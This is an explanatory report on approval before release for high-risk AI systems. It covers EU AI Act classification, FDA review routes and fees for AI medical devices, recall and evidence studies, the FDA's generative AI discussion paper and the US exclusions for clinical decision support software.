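# Approval before release for high-risk AI systems, and the exemptions for medical devices and emergency use

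## What approval before release means

Approval before release, also called prior authorisation, is a form of regulation in which nobody may sell or use a product until a public authority, or a body it appoints, has agreed. Governments have long applied it to medicines, aircraft and nuclear power stations. In artificial intelligence (AI), the United States and the European Union apply it mostly to software that counts as a medical device. China runs a registration procedure for public chatbots, and several US bills would require approval for frontier models, meaning general-purpose AI models at or near the highest capability available at the time.

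Whether an AI system needs approval can depend on a small difference in its intended purpose, the use for which its provider says it is meant. One draft example of a high-risk system in the European Commission's *Essential Services*, a page on the EU's general AI law (the AI Act), is a program that ranks patients in a hospital emergency department by urgency "without performing clinical assessment". The provider must meet set requirements before marketing the program, but it checks its own compliance, and no regulator or outside assessor has to agree. If the provider adds clinical guidance about individual patients, the program is likely to be medical device software, according to the law firm Osborne Clarke in *EU draft guidelines sharpen high-risk AI classification for medtech and digital health* (2026). The Medical Device Regulation would then apply too, and it requires an independent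 assessor's agreement for nearly every device above the lowest risk class.

Urgency alone does not bring outside review in the European example, but in the United States it can keep software under the regulator. The Food and Drug Administration (FDA), which regulates medical devices there, announced in January 2026 guidance that it would not enforce device rules against software that assigns patients with chronic low back pain to a single care pathway for a clinician to review. The same software for patients with acute back pain after an injury remains a device under FDA oversight, as does an algorithm that indicates whether to transfer a stroke patient to a major stroke centre. The FDA reasons that a clinician in a hurry cannot check the basis of the advice, and that people under pressure rely too much on automated suggestions.

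### Approval and its neighbours

People use "approval", "licensing" and "registration" loosely. One indicator in the index *Frontier AI Safety and Governance 2026* (2026) covers "approval, licensing or filing requirements" together, so a country where developers file a form could score the same as one where a regulator can refuse approval. Biber and Ruhl (2016) point out in *The Permit Power Revisited* that the US federal Administrative Procedure Act defines a licence so broadly that it includes certificates, registrations, charters and even statutory exemptions.

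Biber and Ruhl define a permit as an agency's permission to do something that a statute would otherwise prohibit. The statute must provide for the permission, the agency must have discretion over it, and a court must be able to review the decision. Anything that meets these conditions is a permit, whatever it is called. The definition also applies to prior authorisation, except that in the EU consent often comes from a notified body (an independent organisation that a member state designates to assess products) rather than an agency.

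A licence permits a developer or operator to carry on an activity, whereas an approval covers one product. Aviation has something close to both. *Constitutional Law and AI Governance* (2025) describes how the US Federal Aviation Administration issues a type certificate for an aircraft's design and a separate production certificate that allows a manufacturer to build copies of it. A licensed AI developer might release ten models in a year with no separate review of any of them, while product approval would require ten reviews.

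Registration means entering a developer or product on an official list, and notification means telling an authority what a developer is about to do. In their pure form, neither requires consent. But registration becomes approval if officials may refuse an entry and the product cannot lawfully launch without one. Notification can also come with a veto. In what Biber and Ruhl call a notice-of-intent system, the applicant informs the agency and goes ahead unless the agency acts to stop it. Under prior authorisation, the activity is blocked until the agency approves it.

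A regime can also change form over time. *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (2025) outlines one such path for frontier models. Companies would begin by notifying the government of planned training runs, the long and expensive computations that produce a model. Later they might have to submit a risk assessment before each run, and eventually obtain approval for particular runs. That approval would come before the model exists, well before any decision to release it.

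A duty to publish is weaker than any of these. The Great American AI Act, a draft US federal bill, would make developers publish a report on each new frontier model before or at release, according to the Office of Representative Trahan's *GAAIA discussion draft section by section*. The report would cover the model's intended use, risk assessments and mitigation steps. A developer could release the model as soon as it published the report, without waiting for a response. Developers would also have to report critical safety incidents within 15 days to the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), which tests AI models for the US government.

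In law, a process is prior authorisation only if release without consent is unlawful, whereas developers can decline voluntary testing. The *Senate AI Model Access Letter* (Office of Senator Schiff, 2026) describes the review of frontier models before release under Executive Order 14409 as voluntary. The Center for American Progress, a think tank, writes of the Trump administration's "de facto AI model licensing system". Both descriptions may be accurate, since developers may conclude that refusing a voluntary review would harm them too much.

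Liability and recall work after release. A court makes the developer pay for harm, or a regulator orders the product off the market, and either can judge what the product did instead of predicting what it might do. People also get useful products without waiting for approval. However, some people may already have suffered harm by then, and recall requires that somebody can retrieve the product, which is impossible once a model's weights (the numbers that determine its behaviour) are on thousands of private computers.

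### Seven questions about any approval regime

The answers to seven questions give a fairly complete picture of how a regime works.

1. What triggers review? The European Commission, in *Draft Commission guidelines on the classification of high-risk AI systems* (2026), gives two routes to high-risk status. Either the system is a regulated product, or a safety component of one, that must undergo third-party assessment, or its use appears on a list in the AI Act. Other triggers include the developer's revenue and the computing power that went into training.
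2. Who reviews? It may be a public agency, a notified body or the provider itself. The EU calls the last arrangement internal control, and it is not prior authorisation, because the provider needs nobody else's agreement. "High-risk" and "needs approval" are therefore separate matters in EU law.
3. What evidence must the developer supply? In April 2026 the FDA cleared an alarm for sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection, from the company Bayesian Health. The company had spent years working with the agency to settle definitions of sepsis, test the model across different hospitals and patient groups, assess missed cases and excessive alerts, and set up monitoring after release, as MedCity News, in *How Bayesian Health's Sepsis AI Tool Is Decreasing Alerts & Saving Lives* (2026), reports.
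4. What standard decides? In its letter to Bayesian Health, the FDA (2026) found the alarm "substantially equivalent" to devices already lawfully on the market. That is a comparison with existing products, and a tool can pass it without proof that it saves lives. The company's founder, Suchi Saria, told MedCity News that clearance is "only the floor".
5. What happens if the reviewer misses the deadline? The Institute for Security and Technology, in *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2026), commented on a proposal for mandatory CAISI evaluations of frontier models before release. CAISI could not block a model, and developers could ship if it did not finish in time. The institute concluded that the requirement would bind only as far as CAISI had the staff and tools to keep pace.
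6. What counts as a new version? A substantial modification is a change to an approved system large enough to require a new review. Under a strict definition every update goes back into the queue, and under a loose one an approved system can gradually become a different system. The question arises even without approval: the Great American AI Act would require a fresh report for a substantially modified model, as the Future of Privacy Forum's *Frontier AI Goes Federal* explains.
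7. Which exemptions apply?

### Five ways out of review

Exemptions differ in who grants them, how long they last and whether the regulator can take them back.

A permanent exclusion places a class of products outside the regime. US law, for example, excludes some software that supports clinicians' decisions from the definition of a medical device if it meets four criteria, including that the clinician can independently review the basis for the advice. Biber and Ruhl liken such exemptions to safe harbours, because an agency cannot bring a worrying product back under the regime if it meets the terms. This gives developers certainty, but if the legislature defined the class too broadly, or the technology has since changed, the regulator has to wait for new law or defend a narrower reading of the old one.

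Under deference, one regulator leaves a product to another that already covers it. Biber and Ruhl's example is the US Army Corps of Engineers, which justified a general permit for offshore oil and gas structures by saying that the Bureau of Ocean Energy Management already regulates their environmental effects. The EU does something similar for AI in cars and machinery, where each sector's own law contains the AI requirements, as the lawyer Nils Lölfing told Eglovitch (2026), in *EU Commission drafts guidelines on classifying high-risk systems under the AI Act*. Deference avoids duplicate work if the other regulator examines the same risk, but otherwise leaves a gap that neither regulator takes responsibility for.

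A low-risk exemption covers products that belong to the regulated class but seem relatively harmless. A system that translates foreign-language applications for public benefits falls within a listed high-risk use, yet the European Commission would exempt it because it performs only a narrow procedural task. The exemption depends on someone's judgement of the risk, and the provider, who knows the product best, benefits if the risk is judged low.

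A temporary derogation allows a product to be put on the market or into use before the normal procedure is complete. The best-known examples are the emergency use authorisations that the FDA issued during the COVID-19 pandemic. Such permissions need an end date or end condition, and a plan for products still in use when they end.

Enforcement discretion is a regulator's announced choice not to enforce a rule that still applies. The FDA's treatment of software for chronic back pain is an example. Because the guidance is not binding, the agency can start enforcing the rule without new legislation. This makes enforcement discretion the easiest exemption to reverse and the least secure for a developer planning years ahead.

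### When review is worth its cost

Approval holds back safe products along with dangerous ones, so the case for it depends on quantities. A simple rule compares them. Review is worth its cost when

p × q × H > (1 − p) × D × B + C

where p is the chance that the system is seriously harmful, q the chance that review catches a harmful system, H the harm averted by catching it, D the days of delay, B the benefit lost per day and C the cost of the review itself. The left side is the harm that review can expect to avert. The right side is the benefit that people can expect to lose while a safe system waits, plus the cost of the work. The factor (1 − p) appears because holding back a harmful system sacrifices no benefit.

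Suppose p is 0.01, q is 0.5, H is $1 billion, D is 30 days, B is $100,000 and C is $1 million. The left side is 0.01 × 0.5 × $1 billion, or $5 million. The right side is 0.99 × 30 × $100,000 plus $1 million, or $3.97 million, so review is worthwhile. If B, the daily benefit, is $1 million instead, the right side rises to $30.7 million and review is no longer worthwhile, although the system is just as dangerous.

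Review is only narrowly worthwhile in the first case. With the other numbers unchanged, it stops being worthwhile if p falls below about 0.8 per cent, if q falls below about 0.4, or if B exceeds roughly $135,000 a day. Nobody can estimate the danger of a new AI system to within a fifth of a percentage point. In close cases, the rule is more useful for finding which quantity matters most than for deciding whether review is worthwhile.

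Real delays can be much longer than 30 days. The FDA received the submission for the Bayesian Health alarm on 6 March 2025 and decided on it on 30 April 2026, 420 days later, according to its *510(k) Premarket Notification* (2026) record. With that delay and the other numbers from the first example, review is worthwhile only if a day's benefit is worth less than about $9,600. The true figure could be far higher for a tool that speeds up sepsis treatment, since each hour of delayed treatment can reduce survival by 8%, according to CIDRAP's *FDA clears first AI-based early warning system for sepsis*. But hospitals were already using the tool before clearance. D should count only the days on which review keeps a product from people who would otherwise use it, which may have been a small part of the 420 in this case.

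The value of q depends on the evidence. Malcom's *Epic sepsis model's ability to predict depends on hospital factors* reports that a sepsis model from the software company Epic Systems, used in more than half of US hospitals, performed worse in hospitals with more sepsis cases, more cancer patients and more patients with several conditions. A reviewer who saw results from only a few favourable hospitals could pass a tool that fails elsewhere. Post-market monitoring, the collection of evidence on performance and harm after release, can find such failures when a single review before release cannot.

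The rule also leaves out safe systems that a reviewer wrongly refuses. If reviewers refuse 3 per cent of safe systems, and each refusal costs a year of benefits at $100,000 a day, or $36.5 million, the expected loss is about $1.1 million per safe system, enough to reverse the result of the first example. C also omits the effect on competition. Biber and Ruhl observe that permit costs are often fixed, so they burden small firms most and favour companies that already know the procedure.

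A calculation for one product also omits a benefit of review. Applications give a regulator information about a whole class of products, which Biber and Ruhl count among the main uses of individual permits. What the FDA learns about measuring sepsis alarms from one applicant can improve its judgement of the next.

The rule works least well for irreversible harms. H should include only the harm that recall or liability would not have prevented. A hospital can switch off a faulty triage tool once staff notice the errors, so some of the harm is avoidable without prior review and should be left out of H. Irreversible harm allows no such deduction. The rule also treats a 1 per cent chance of losing $1 billion as equal to a certain loss of $10 million. That is reasonable for a regulator who handles hundreds of independent, moderate risks, because the losses average out. It is much harder to defend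 when one failure could be catastrophic, because an authority can release a delayed system later but cannot reverse the damage from one it released too early.

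## How the US Food and Drug Administration reviews AI medical devices

The FDA tries to match the amount of review to the risk. It puts each medical device into one of three risk classes, and the class largely determines what the maker must submit before selling it. AI devices follow the same routes as other devices, whether the product is software that looks for strokes on brain scans or an infusion pump. The exceptions to these routes are software that Congress has excluded from the definition of a device and products that the FDA authorises for an emergency.

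### Three classes and three routes

Class I covers low-risk devices, Class II moderate-risk devices and Class III high-risk devices, according to the Congressional Research Service's *FDA Regulation of AI-Enabled Devices* (2026), a briefing for members of Congress. Makers in every class must register with the FDA, run a quality system and report adverse events. Most Class I devices need no review before sale. AI devices have usually fallen into Class II.

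Class II devices usually reach the market through the 510(k) process, named after a section of the US Food, Drug, and Cosmetic Act. The maker submits a comparison of its device with a predicate, which is a device already lawfully on the market. The FDA clears the new device if it is "substantially equivalent" to the predicate in intended use, technological characteristics and performance testing. The maker does not have to run a trial in which clinicians use the device on new patients.

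A device of low or moderate risk with no predicate can take the De Novo route. The maker has to show that general controls, with or without special controls for that type of device, give reasonable assurance of safety and effectiveness. If the FDA grants the request, makers of later devices can use the device as a predicate in their own 510(k) submissions.

Class III devices go through premarket approval (PMA). The maker must provide clinical evidence that the device itself is safe and effective, and showing that it resembles an older product is not enough.

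The fees in the table apply from October 2026 to September 2027 and come from the FDA's *Medical Device User Fee Amendments (MDUFA)* page. They are about 10% higher than a year earlier, when a 510(k) cost $26,067. The review goals come from the trade publication MedTech Dive and from *MDUFA VI vs. MDUFA V*, a guide by Innolitics, a consultancy that prepares FDA submissions.

| Route | Standard | Fee | Small-business fee | Review goal |
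|---|---|---|---|---|
| 510(k) | Substantial equivalence to a marketed device | $28,653 | $7,163 | Average of 112 days in total |
| De Novo | Reasonable assurance of safety and effectiveness from general or special controls | $191,020 | $47,755 | 150 FDA days for 70% of requests |
| PMA | Reasonable assurance of safety and effectiveness, with clinical evidence | $636,732 | $159,183 | Average of 285 days in total |

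The last column uses two kinds of day. The FDA's *Performance Report to Congress* defines "FDA days" as those on which a submission is under review at the agency. Total time also includes the days a company spends answering the agency's questions, so it matters more to an applicant waiting for revenue. The FDA aims to decide 90% of PMA applications that need no advisory panel within 180 FDA days, and it did so in 71 of the 73 decisions it had made on applications from fiscal year 2025, according to its *Quarterly Update on Medical Device Performance Goals* (2026). Total time can be much longer. In the first half of 2026, the average original PMA took about 599 days from start to finish and the average 510(k) about 156, according to an analysis by the investment bank BTIG reported in MedTech Dive.

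### One alarm from submission to clearance

Bayesian Health submitted its sepsis alarm through the 510(k) pathway after years of preparatory work with the FDA. Much of the review of an AI device can happen during this preparation, because once the company and the FDA have agreed on how to define the illness and test the model, the later submission mostly reports the results.

In a 510(k), FDA staff first check that the file is complete and then compare the device with its predicate. If something is missing, they can put the file on hold, which stops the FDA's clock until the company replies. The alarm took 420 days from submission to clearance, nearly four times the 112-day goal and well over twice the recent average. That total includes any time the company took to reply, so the FDA's own review may have been shorter.

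Clearance let Bayesian Health market its sepsis alarm as a medical device and subjected the company to the duties that apply to all devices, such as reporting adverse events. The alarm can also now serve as a predicate, meaning that a competitor can apply by comparing its own sepsis software with it. That competitor will probably have less to settle with the agency beforehand.

### Changing a model after clearance

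The FDA's system is designed for devices that change little after review. A maker that significantly changes a cleared or approved device generally has to file a new 510(k) or a supplement to the original PMA. This suits AI models poorly, because makers often want to retrain them as they collect data from more hospitals.

If a company retrained a cleared model every three months and each version needed a new 510(k), it would pay $114,612 a year in fees. The delay would be a larger problem. Reviews take 156 days on average, so the next version would be ready before the FDA had cleared the last one, and hospitals would always run an outdated model. The company might reasonably decide to stop improving the model.

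A predetermined change control plan lets the maker of an AI device make certain changes without a new submission. In its original submission, the maker describes the changes it intends to make and how it will assess them, and the FDA reviews the plan together with the device. The maker can then make those changes as long as it follows the plan and the device remains safe and effective. The FDA proposed the idea in 2019, Congress wrote it into law in 2022, and the agency published final guidance on plans for AI devices in August 2025, according to the Congressional Research Service.

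For example, a plan for a sepsis alarm might allow retraining on records from new hospitals, keep the same vital signs and laboratory results as inputs, and require each new version to detect at least 80% of sepsis cases in a fixed test set without exceeding a set rate of false alarms. A version that passed could go straight into use. Offering the alarm for newborn babies would fall outside the plan, so the company would have to apply again. Yujan Shrestha of Innolitics has compared the arrangement to writing software tests first and having the agency approve them.

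Such a plan defines in advance what counts as a new version. Its weak point is the test set, because if patients or hospital practice change and the test set does not, each new version can pass while the device gets worse in use.

### How many devices, and for whom

*Three Decades of Food and Drug Administration Authorizations* (Golshani and Joseph, 2026) counts 1,430 authorisations on the agency's public list of AI devices between September 1995 and December 2025, including 331 in 2025 alone. The average from 1995 to 2014 was 1.8 a year. The 510(k) route accounted for 1,376 of the total, or 96.2%, against 37 De Novo decisions and 17 PMAs. Nearly all devices described as "FDA-approved AI" were therefore authorised because the agency found them equivalent to another device.

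Most of the authorisations on the list are for medical imaging. The FDA's radiology panel handled 1,094 of them (76.5%), the cardiovascular panel 136 and the neurology panel 65. Pathology had nine, obstetrics and gynaecology four, and psychiatry none, although a psychiatric tool could be on the list under another panel. Golshani and Joseph suggest that one plausible reason for radiology's large share is that it has large stores of labelled images in a standard format.

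Golshani and Joseph see no sustained fall in radiology's share. Lee and Youn's *Clinical Specialty Expansion of AI-Enabled and Machine Learning–Enabled Medical Devices* (2026) uses the same 1,430 records and reports a fall from 85.5% in 2020–2022 to 77.5% in 2023–2025. The two results are compatible because Lee and Youn compared the latest period with a peak. The studies also count different numbers of companies, 740 in one and 576 in the other. Golshani and Joseph treated every company name as a separate firm, so their estimate that two-thirds of companies have only one authorised device is probably too high.

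Both studies count authorisations, so an updated product with a new clearance appears twice. The FDA's list also misses some devices that contain AI. The total has still kept growing. The Medical Futurist's *The Current State Of Over 1600 FDA-Approved, AI-Based Medical Devices*, based on the outlet's own database, lists 181 for 2026 so far.

### Recalls and clinical evidence

*Early Recalls and Clinical Validation Gaps in Artificial Intelligence–Enabled Medical Devices* (Lee, Kramer and colleagues, *JAMA Health Forum*, 2025) checked 950 cleared AI devices against the FDA's recall database in November 2024. Sixty devices (6.3%) had been recalled at least once, for a total of 182 recalls. Errors in diagnosis or measurement caused 109 of these. About 43% of the recalls came within a year of clearance, roughly double the rate for 510(k) devices in general.

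The study also grouped devices by whether their public FDA summaries reported no testing, tests on existing data, or a prospective trial. After adjustment for company type, clearance year and medical specialty, devices with no reported testing had 2.8 times the odds of a recall (95% confidence interval 1.6 to 4.7). Devices from publicly traded companies had 5.9 times the odds, with a wide interval of 2.4 to 14.6.

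The 43% is a share of recalls, not devices, so a few products with many recalls each can change it a lot. Only about 3.4% of the devices had a recall in their first year. Lee and colleagues suggest that investor pressure to launch quickly may explain the result for public companies. It may also be that large companies sell more units to more hospitals, so more people could notice a fault.

A second team got a weaker result from a similar set of products. Ren, Zheng and colleagues (2026), in *Clinical Evidence and FDA Recalls of Artificial Intelligence–Enabled Medical Devices*, followed 903 devices up to August 2024, of which 43 had a recall. Before adjustment, 7.8% of the devices without a clinical performance study had a recall, against 2.6% of those with one. After adjusting for other device features, the estimated chance of a recall within a year for a typical radiology device was 4.9%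 without a study and 3.7% with one, and the ranges of uncertainty overlapped almost entirely.

The model may understate the effect of testing because it also adjusted for problems that users reported after release. If poor testing leads to such problems, adjusting for them removes part of the effect the model was meant to measure. However, the kind of product mattered more than the evidence behind it. Makers had recalled 12.1% of the devices that combined software with hardware, but only 2.1% of those that were software alone. A scanner recalled for a faulty part counts as a recalled AI device even if its algorithm works correctly.

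AI devices without clinical studies are more likely to be recalled, but the size of the link is uncertain. Recalls are also a crude measure of whether a device works. Makers recall a product when somebody notices a fault, so a device that fails to help patients unnoticed may never be recalled.

There is little evidence that AI devices help patients. Abulibdeh, Cajas Ordóñez and colleagues (2026), in *1,357 AI medical devices cleared, 3 actually tested on patient outcomes*, searched for trials of every AI device that the FDA had authorised by 5 December 2025, after removing duplicates. They linked 34 devices (2.5%) to a registered trial. Of these trials, 28 measured diagnostic accuracy or another stand-in for patients' health. Only three measured an outcome that directly affects patients, such as death, serious illness or the ability to live independently. Radiology had three registered trials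 for 1,059 devices.

The search began from trial numbers in the FDA's summaries, so it will have missed trials that companies did not mention there. Not every device needs an outcome trial. For software that measures the volume of a heart chamber, showing that the measurement is accurate may be enough. The case for a trial is much stronger when a tool changes what clinicians do, as a sepsis alarm does.

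Reports of clinical studies can also lack detail. In *Generalizability of FDA-Approved AI-Enabled Medical Devices for Clinical Use*, an earlier analysis of the same 903 products, 13 of the 43 recalled devices had a clinical performance study, and the study's design was described for only four of the 13.

### The argument over chains of equivalence

Critics connect this lack of evidence to the 510(k) process itself. Device C may be cleared as equivalent to device B, which was cleared as equivalent to device A. If nobody tested A thoroughly, the whole chain rests on very little evidence. Abulibdeh and colleagues argue that such chains pass gaps in evidence from one product to the next.

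Performance can also decline along a chain of clearances. Suppose that reviewers accept a new device whose sensitivity, the share of sick patients it detects, is up to two percentage points below its predicate's. A device descended through five clearances from one with 90% sensitivity could then detect only 80% of cases, even though every comparison met this standard. This is the worst case. Reviewers also look at each device's own test results, and makers have commercial reasons to outperform their competitors.

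Lee and colleagues propose that the FDA either require a prospective evaluation before clearance or issue clearances that expire unless the maker supplies confirming data by a set date. The second option would get a useful tool to patients sooner, but the agency would have to be willing to withdraw a product that hospitals had come to depend on.

The FDA says the devices on its list have met the legal requirements, which include "a focused review of the devices' overall safety and effectiveness" and of whether the study population was diverse enough for the intended use, according to a statement in AuntMinnie's *FDA updates its list of AI, machine learning-enabled medical devices*. This answers the charge that nobody checks the devices, but it does less to address the critics' main complaint about what the check consists of. A competent review may still have only retrospective accuracy figures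 to work with. Abulibdeh and colleagues concede that missing publications do not prove poor oversight, because the FDA also sees data that the public does not.

Device makers reply that the present system already adjusts to risk. An industry submission quoted in RAPS's *Industry groups urge FDA to use existing controls to monitor AI-assisted devices* calls the framework "proven effective" and notes that it allows for mandatory studies of high-risk devices after release. The FDA can also loosen requirements by exempting types of Class II device from the 510(k), according to the Congressional Research Service, which notes that several types of AI radiology software had been under consideration for this.

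People disagree along similar lines about how to monitor devices after release. When the FDA asked how it should measure the performance of AI devices in use, it received more than 100 comments. Patients called for stronger reporting, while device companies wanted the agency to keep to its existing rules, MedTech Dive reported. Congress has since told the FDA to report whether it needs new legal powers to oversee devices after release.

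Device makers are right that a large trial for every image-measuring tool would cost more than it is worth. Their argument for clearing a device by comparing it with an earlier one, called the predicate, is strongest for small variations on well-understood products. It is weaker for devices that give new kinds of advice, where the predicate may have little in common with the new device beyond its intended use.

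### Generative AI and the August 2026 discussion paper

Generative AI, which can write text or hold a conversation, is even harder to test with this method. A conventional device answers one question, such as whether a scan shows a bleed, so testers can compare its answers with the correct ones. A chatbot can be asked anything and may word its answer differently each time.

In June 2026 the Congressional Research Service found that the FDA did not appear to have authorised any generative AI device. MedTech Dive later wrote that no device on the market used the technology "in a regulated way". Innolitics' *FDA Releases Generative AI Medical Device Discussion Paper* (2026) points to an apparent exception, a product from UpDoc that the FDA cleared through a 510(k) in December 2025. The product uses a language model for the conversation, but a fixed protocol determines the medical content, so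 whether it counts as a generative AI device depends on which of these functions is considered.

The FDA has given breakthrough designation to several tools that draft radiology reports, including one from Harrison.ai. The designation gives developers closer contact with the agency during development and review. According to the company's press release, *Harrison.ai Receives FDA Breakthrough Device Designation* (2026), only 16% of devices with the designation ever reach authorisation.

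In August 2026, the FDA published *Considerations for the Regulation of Generative AI-Enabled Medical Devices*, a discussion paper with 26 questions for the public. The paper sets no policy, and the FDA says it is neither draft nor final guidance and does not communicate what evidence the agency will expect. It also leaves open whether the FDA has the legal power to do what the paper discusses.

The risk of AI software depends on how independently it acts and how bad the consequences would be if somebody relied on a wrong answer. At the lowest level of independence, the software gives information that points to no particular action, such as a heart-risk score. At the next level, it gives information that directs somebody to act. Above that, it acts under a clinician's supervision, and at the highest level it acts with no supervision.

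Innolitics reports examples that show how the axes combine. Advice to put hydrocortisone cream on a poison ivy rash carries little risk, but advice on whether to go to hospital with chest pain carries a lot, even though both are only information. Among software that acts on its own, prescribing antibiotics for a confirmed throat infection ranks below starting clot-dissolving treatment for a stroke.

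The FDA would judge an answer by its substance, so an instruction would still count as one if "talk to your doctor" were added to it. It would look at whole conversations, because a chat that begins with general information can end by telling a patient what to do. Functions for patients might rank as higher risk than the same functions for clinicians, since patients are less able to spot a mistake. Excessive caution also counts as a failure, because software that sends everybody to the emergency department does harm.

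The FDA is considering a two-stage competency assessment for generative AI devices, similar to how medical boards assess physicians. The boards examine a physician's knowledge and reasoning and then observe her in practice, rather than test her on every case she might meet. The FDA would assess the finished product as patients or clinicians will use it, not the underlying model alone.

The first stage is benchmarking, which means running many tests without patients. The paper lists ten elements. Three concern safety: recognising emergencies, staying within the device's scope and admitting uncertainty. Four concern clinical skill: medical knowledge, taking a history, calculating doses and communicating clearly. Two cover consistency when questions are repeated or reworded, and performance across groups of patients. The tenth applies to systems that carry out tasks by themselves.

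The second stage is clinical confirmation, and the FDA describes five forms of it. The least demanding is a test on stored patient data. A company might also run the device in a hospital without showing its answers to staff, have trained actors play patients, or ask clinicians to judge how it handles real cases. The most demanding is a prospective study, which not every device would need.

The analogy with physicians has limits. A language model that passes a pharmacology exam sometimes gets the subject wrong when a patient words a question oddly, which seldom happens with a person who has passed. Consistency testing is meant to catch these errors. Another problem, which the FDA acknowledges, is that a model may have been trained on the questions in public benchmarks.

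Rare errors are harder to catch in testing. If a chatbot gives a dangerous answer once in 10,000 conversations, a test of 1,000 conversations has about a 90% chance of finding none (0.9999^1,000 ≈ 0.905). To be 95% confident that the rate is below one in 10,000, testers would need roughly 30,000 conversations without a failure. No trial with actors or patients will come near that number, although automated benchmarking could. At an error rate of one in 10,000, a service that handles a million conversations a year would produce about 100 dangerous answers.

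In the paper, the FDA asks whether it should accept more uncertainty before release in exchange for closer monitoring afterwards. The device's maker could repeat the original benchmarks at intervals, have independent clinicians review samples of real conversations, and watch for drift in performance.

Many makers will build their devices on a foundation model, a general-purpose model from another company. That company can change the model without asking the device maker, which may change how the device behaves. The FDA asks how makers should handle such changes. One possibility is to retest the device on its original benchmarks, perhaps under a change control plan.

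The agency also suggests a voluntary master file, in which the developer of a foundation model would confidentially give the FDA details of its training data, its known failures in health care and its commitments to announce updates. Device makers could refer to the file with the developer's permission. The file would not authorise the model for any medical use, and each maker would still have to prove its own device safe and effective (Applied Clinical Trials, 2026). The FDA recognises that developers have little incentive to take part, so device makers could still lack this information.

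### The response

The FDA received more than 500 comments with widely differing advice, according to RAPS's *GenAI*. The U.S. Chamber of Commerce's *Chamber Comments on FDA's Generative AI Medical Device Framework* (2026) supports the concept of the two axes but asks the FDA to refine them and use them to guide risk management and expectations about evidence. The Chamber also wants the framework to exclude software that is not legally a device. It warns that a badly calibrated framework could delay patients' access to useful tools, deter investment or let other countries take the lead in medical AI.

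Innolitics supports accepting monitoring after release in place of evidence before it. It argues that a study before release captures one version of a model in one population, and that the cost can bankrupt a small company before it has sold anything. The firm makes its money by getting such products through review, but its point about versions is sound. The recall figures only partly support relying on monitoring. Many recalls come early, so close monitoring in the first year should find a good share of the faults. However, 108 of the 182 recalls that Lee and colleagues counted were still open when their study ended, 20 of them after more than three years. An open recall may only be waiting for paperwork, but monitoring protects patients only if somebody acts promptly on what it finds.

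The disagreement over the FDA's legal powers predates its discussion paper. *Stakeholders disagree over FDA’s regulatory approach to generative AI* (Al-Faruque, 2025) reported that, after an FDA advisory meeting in November 2024, the device makers' association AdvaMed argued that the agency could already regulate generative AI with its existing tools, while the American College of Radiology wanted new pathways. Mondaq's *FDA’s Generative AI Discussion Paper Signals A Break From The Past* says the approach in the discussion paper would "almost certainly" need a change in the statute.

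Rick Abramson, director of the FDA's Digital Health Center of Excellence, has said the goal is formal guidance, according to Mondaq's *FDA Seeks Input On How To Regulate Generative AI-Enabled Medical Devices*. Guidance can explain how the agency interprets current law, including what a company should submit to show that a chatbot is equivalent to its predicate. Only Congress could replace the substantial equivalence standard with an examination of competence.

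## Medical software that reaches US patients without FDA review

In December 2016, the 21st Century Cures Act removed five kinds of software function from the definition of a medical device in the Food, Drug, and Cosmetic Act. They cover hospital administration, healthy living, electronic patient records, the transfer and display of data, and some clinical decision support, meaning software that helps a clinician diagnose or treat a patient. A developer whose product fits one of these exclusions needs no FDA clearance and does not have to report injuries to the agency. The developer can also decide for itself whether the product fits, and start selling without asking the FDA.

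### Four criteria for decision support

Under section 520(o)(1)(E) of the Act, decision-support software is not a device if it meets all four of these criteria:

1. It does not acquire, process or analyse a medical image, a signal from a laboratory test instrument, or a pattern or signal from equipment such as a heart monitor.
2. It displays, analyses or prints medical information about a patient, or other medical information such as clinical guidelines.
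3. It supports or provides recommendations to a health care professional about preventing, diagnosing or treating a disease.
4. It enables that professional to review the basis for the recommendations independently, so that she does not rely primarily on them when she decides about an individual patient.

The first two criteria concern the software's inputs. The FDA's *Clinical Decision Support Software* (2022) classifies a single blood glucose result from a laboratory as medical information, but the stream of readings from a continuous glucose monitor as a pattern. The agency acknowledges that the two lie on a continuum.

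The third and fourth criteria concern the software's output and who receives it. Software that advises patients or their carers fails the third, however good the advice is. For the fourth, the FDA recommends that developers explain in plain language which inputs the software uses, how it reaches its recommendations, what data it is based on and how well it performed in validation studies. One of the agency's examples, a program that suggests follow-up options after a mammogram, fails only this criterion. Its developer trained it on 100,000 cases from ten sites but does not properly disclose the inputs, the make-up of the data or the variables that led to a given suggestion, so the program counts as a device.

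The health secretary can bring an excluded software function back under FDA oversight, after notice and a comment period, by finding that it would be reasonably likely to have serious adverse health consequences.

### What changed in January 2026

In 2022 the FDA interpreted the third criterion to exclude software that gives a "specific output" or is used for "time-critical" decisions, although neither term appears in any of the four criteria. It reasoned that software which gives a single answer, or gives one in an emergency, directs clinicians instead of supporting them. Under this interpretation, software that listed treatments for an irregular heartbeat could avoid review, but software that named only one could not. Software that gave a risk score for a particular disease was also a device, because the score counted as a specific output.

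The January 2026 guidance keeps this reading of single answers, but the FDA does not intend to apply device rules when only one option is clinically appropriate and the software meets the other criteria. The guidance also moved urgency out of the third criterion, though the FDA still considers it under the fourth. *Clinical Decision Support Software, Final Guidance* (Faruq and Deoras, 2026), a set of slides from an FDA webinar, pairs software that benefits from the change with similar software that does not.

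| Software | FDA does not enforce device rules | FDA still regulates | Criterion failed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Heart risk score | Risk of future events, from weight, smoking, blood pressure and a blood test | The same score for the next 24 hours | 4 |
| Lung transplant risk | Risk of death within 90 days or a year | Risk of death in hospital, from near-real-time readings | 4 |
| Antibiotic choice | One drug, from symptoms and recent history | The same, with analysis of spectroscopy data | 1 |
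| Radiology report | Draft summary and diagnosis, from the radiologist's findings | The same, from the image itself | 1 |

The pairs leave many cases in between unresolved. A heart risk score for the next 24 hours is a device in practice and a long-range one is not, but a developer with a seven-day score has to guess. The law firm Covington's *5 Key Takeaways from FDA's Revised Clinical Decision Support (CDS) Software Guidance* (2026) also notes that the FDA did not define how a developer should judge whether a single recommendation is "clinically appropriate". One of the webinar examples gives some guidance by allowing a program to offer a single diagnosis when the alternatives are highly improbable. The developer still makes that judgement, and the FDA does not check it before patients are affected.

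### Wellness products

On the same day, 6 January 2026, the FDA issued a companion document, *General Wellness* (2026), for products that promote a healthy lifestyle. Under this document, the agency will not examine whether a low-risk wellness product is a device. The product must have only wellness uses, such as fitness, sleep or stress management. It must not pierce the skin, go inside the body or use a technology, such as a laser, that could hurt people unless specific controls are in place.

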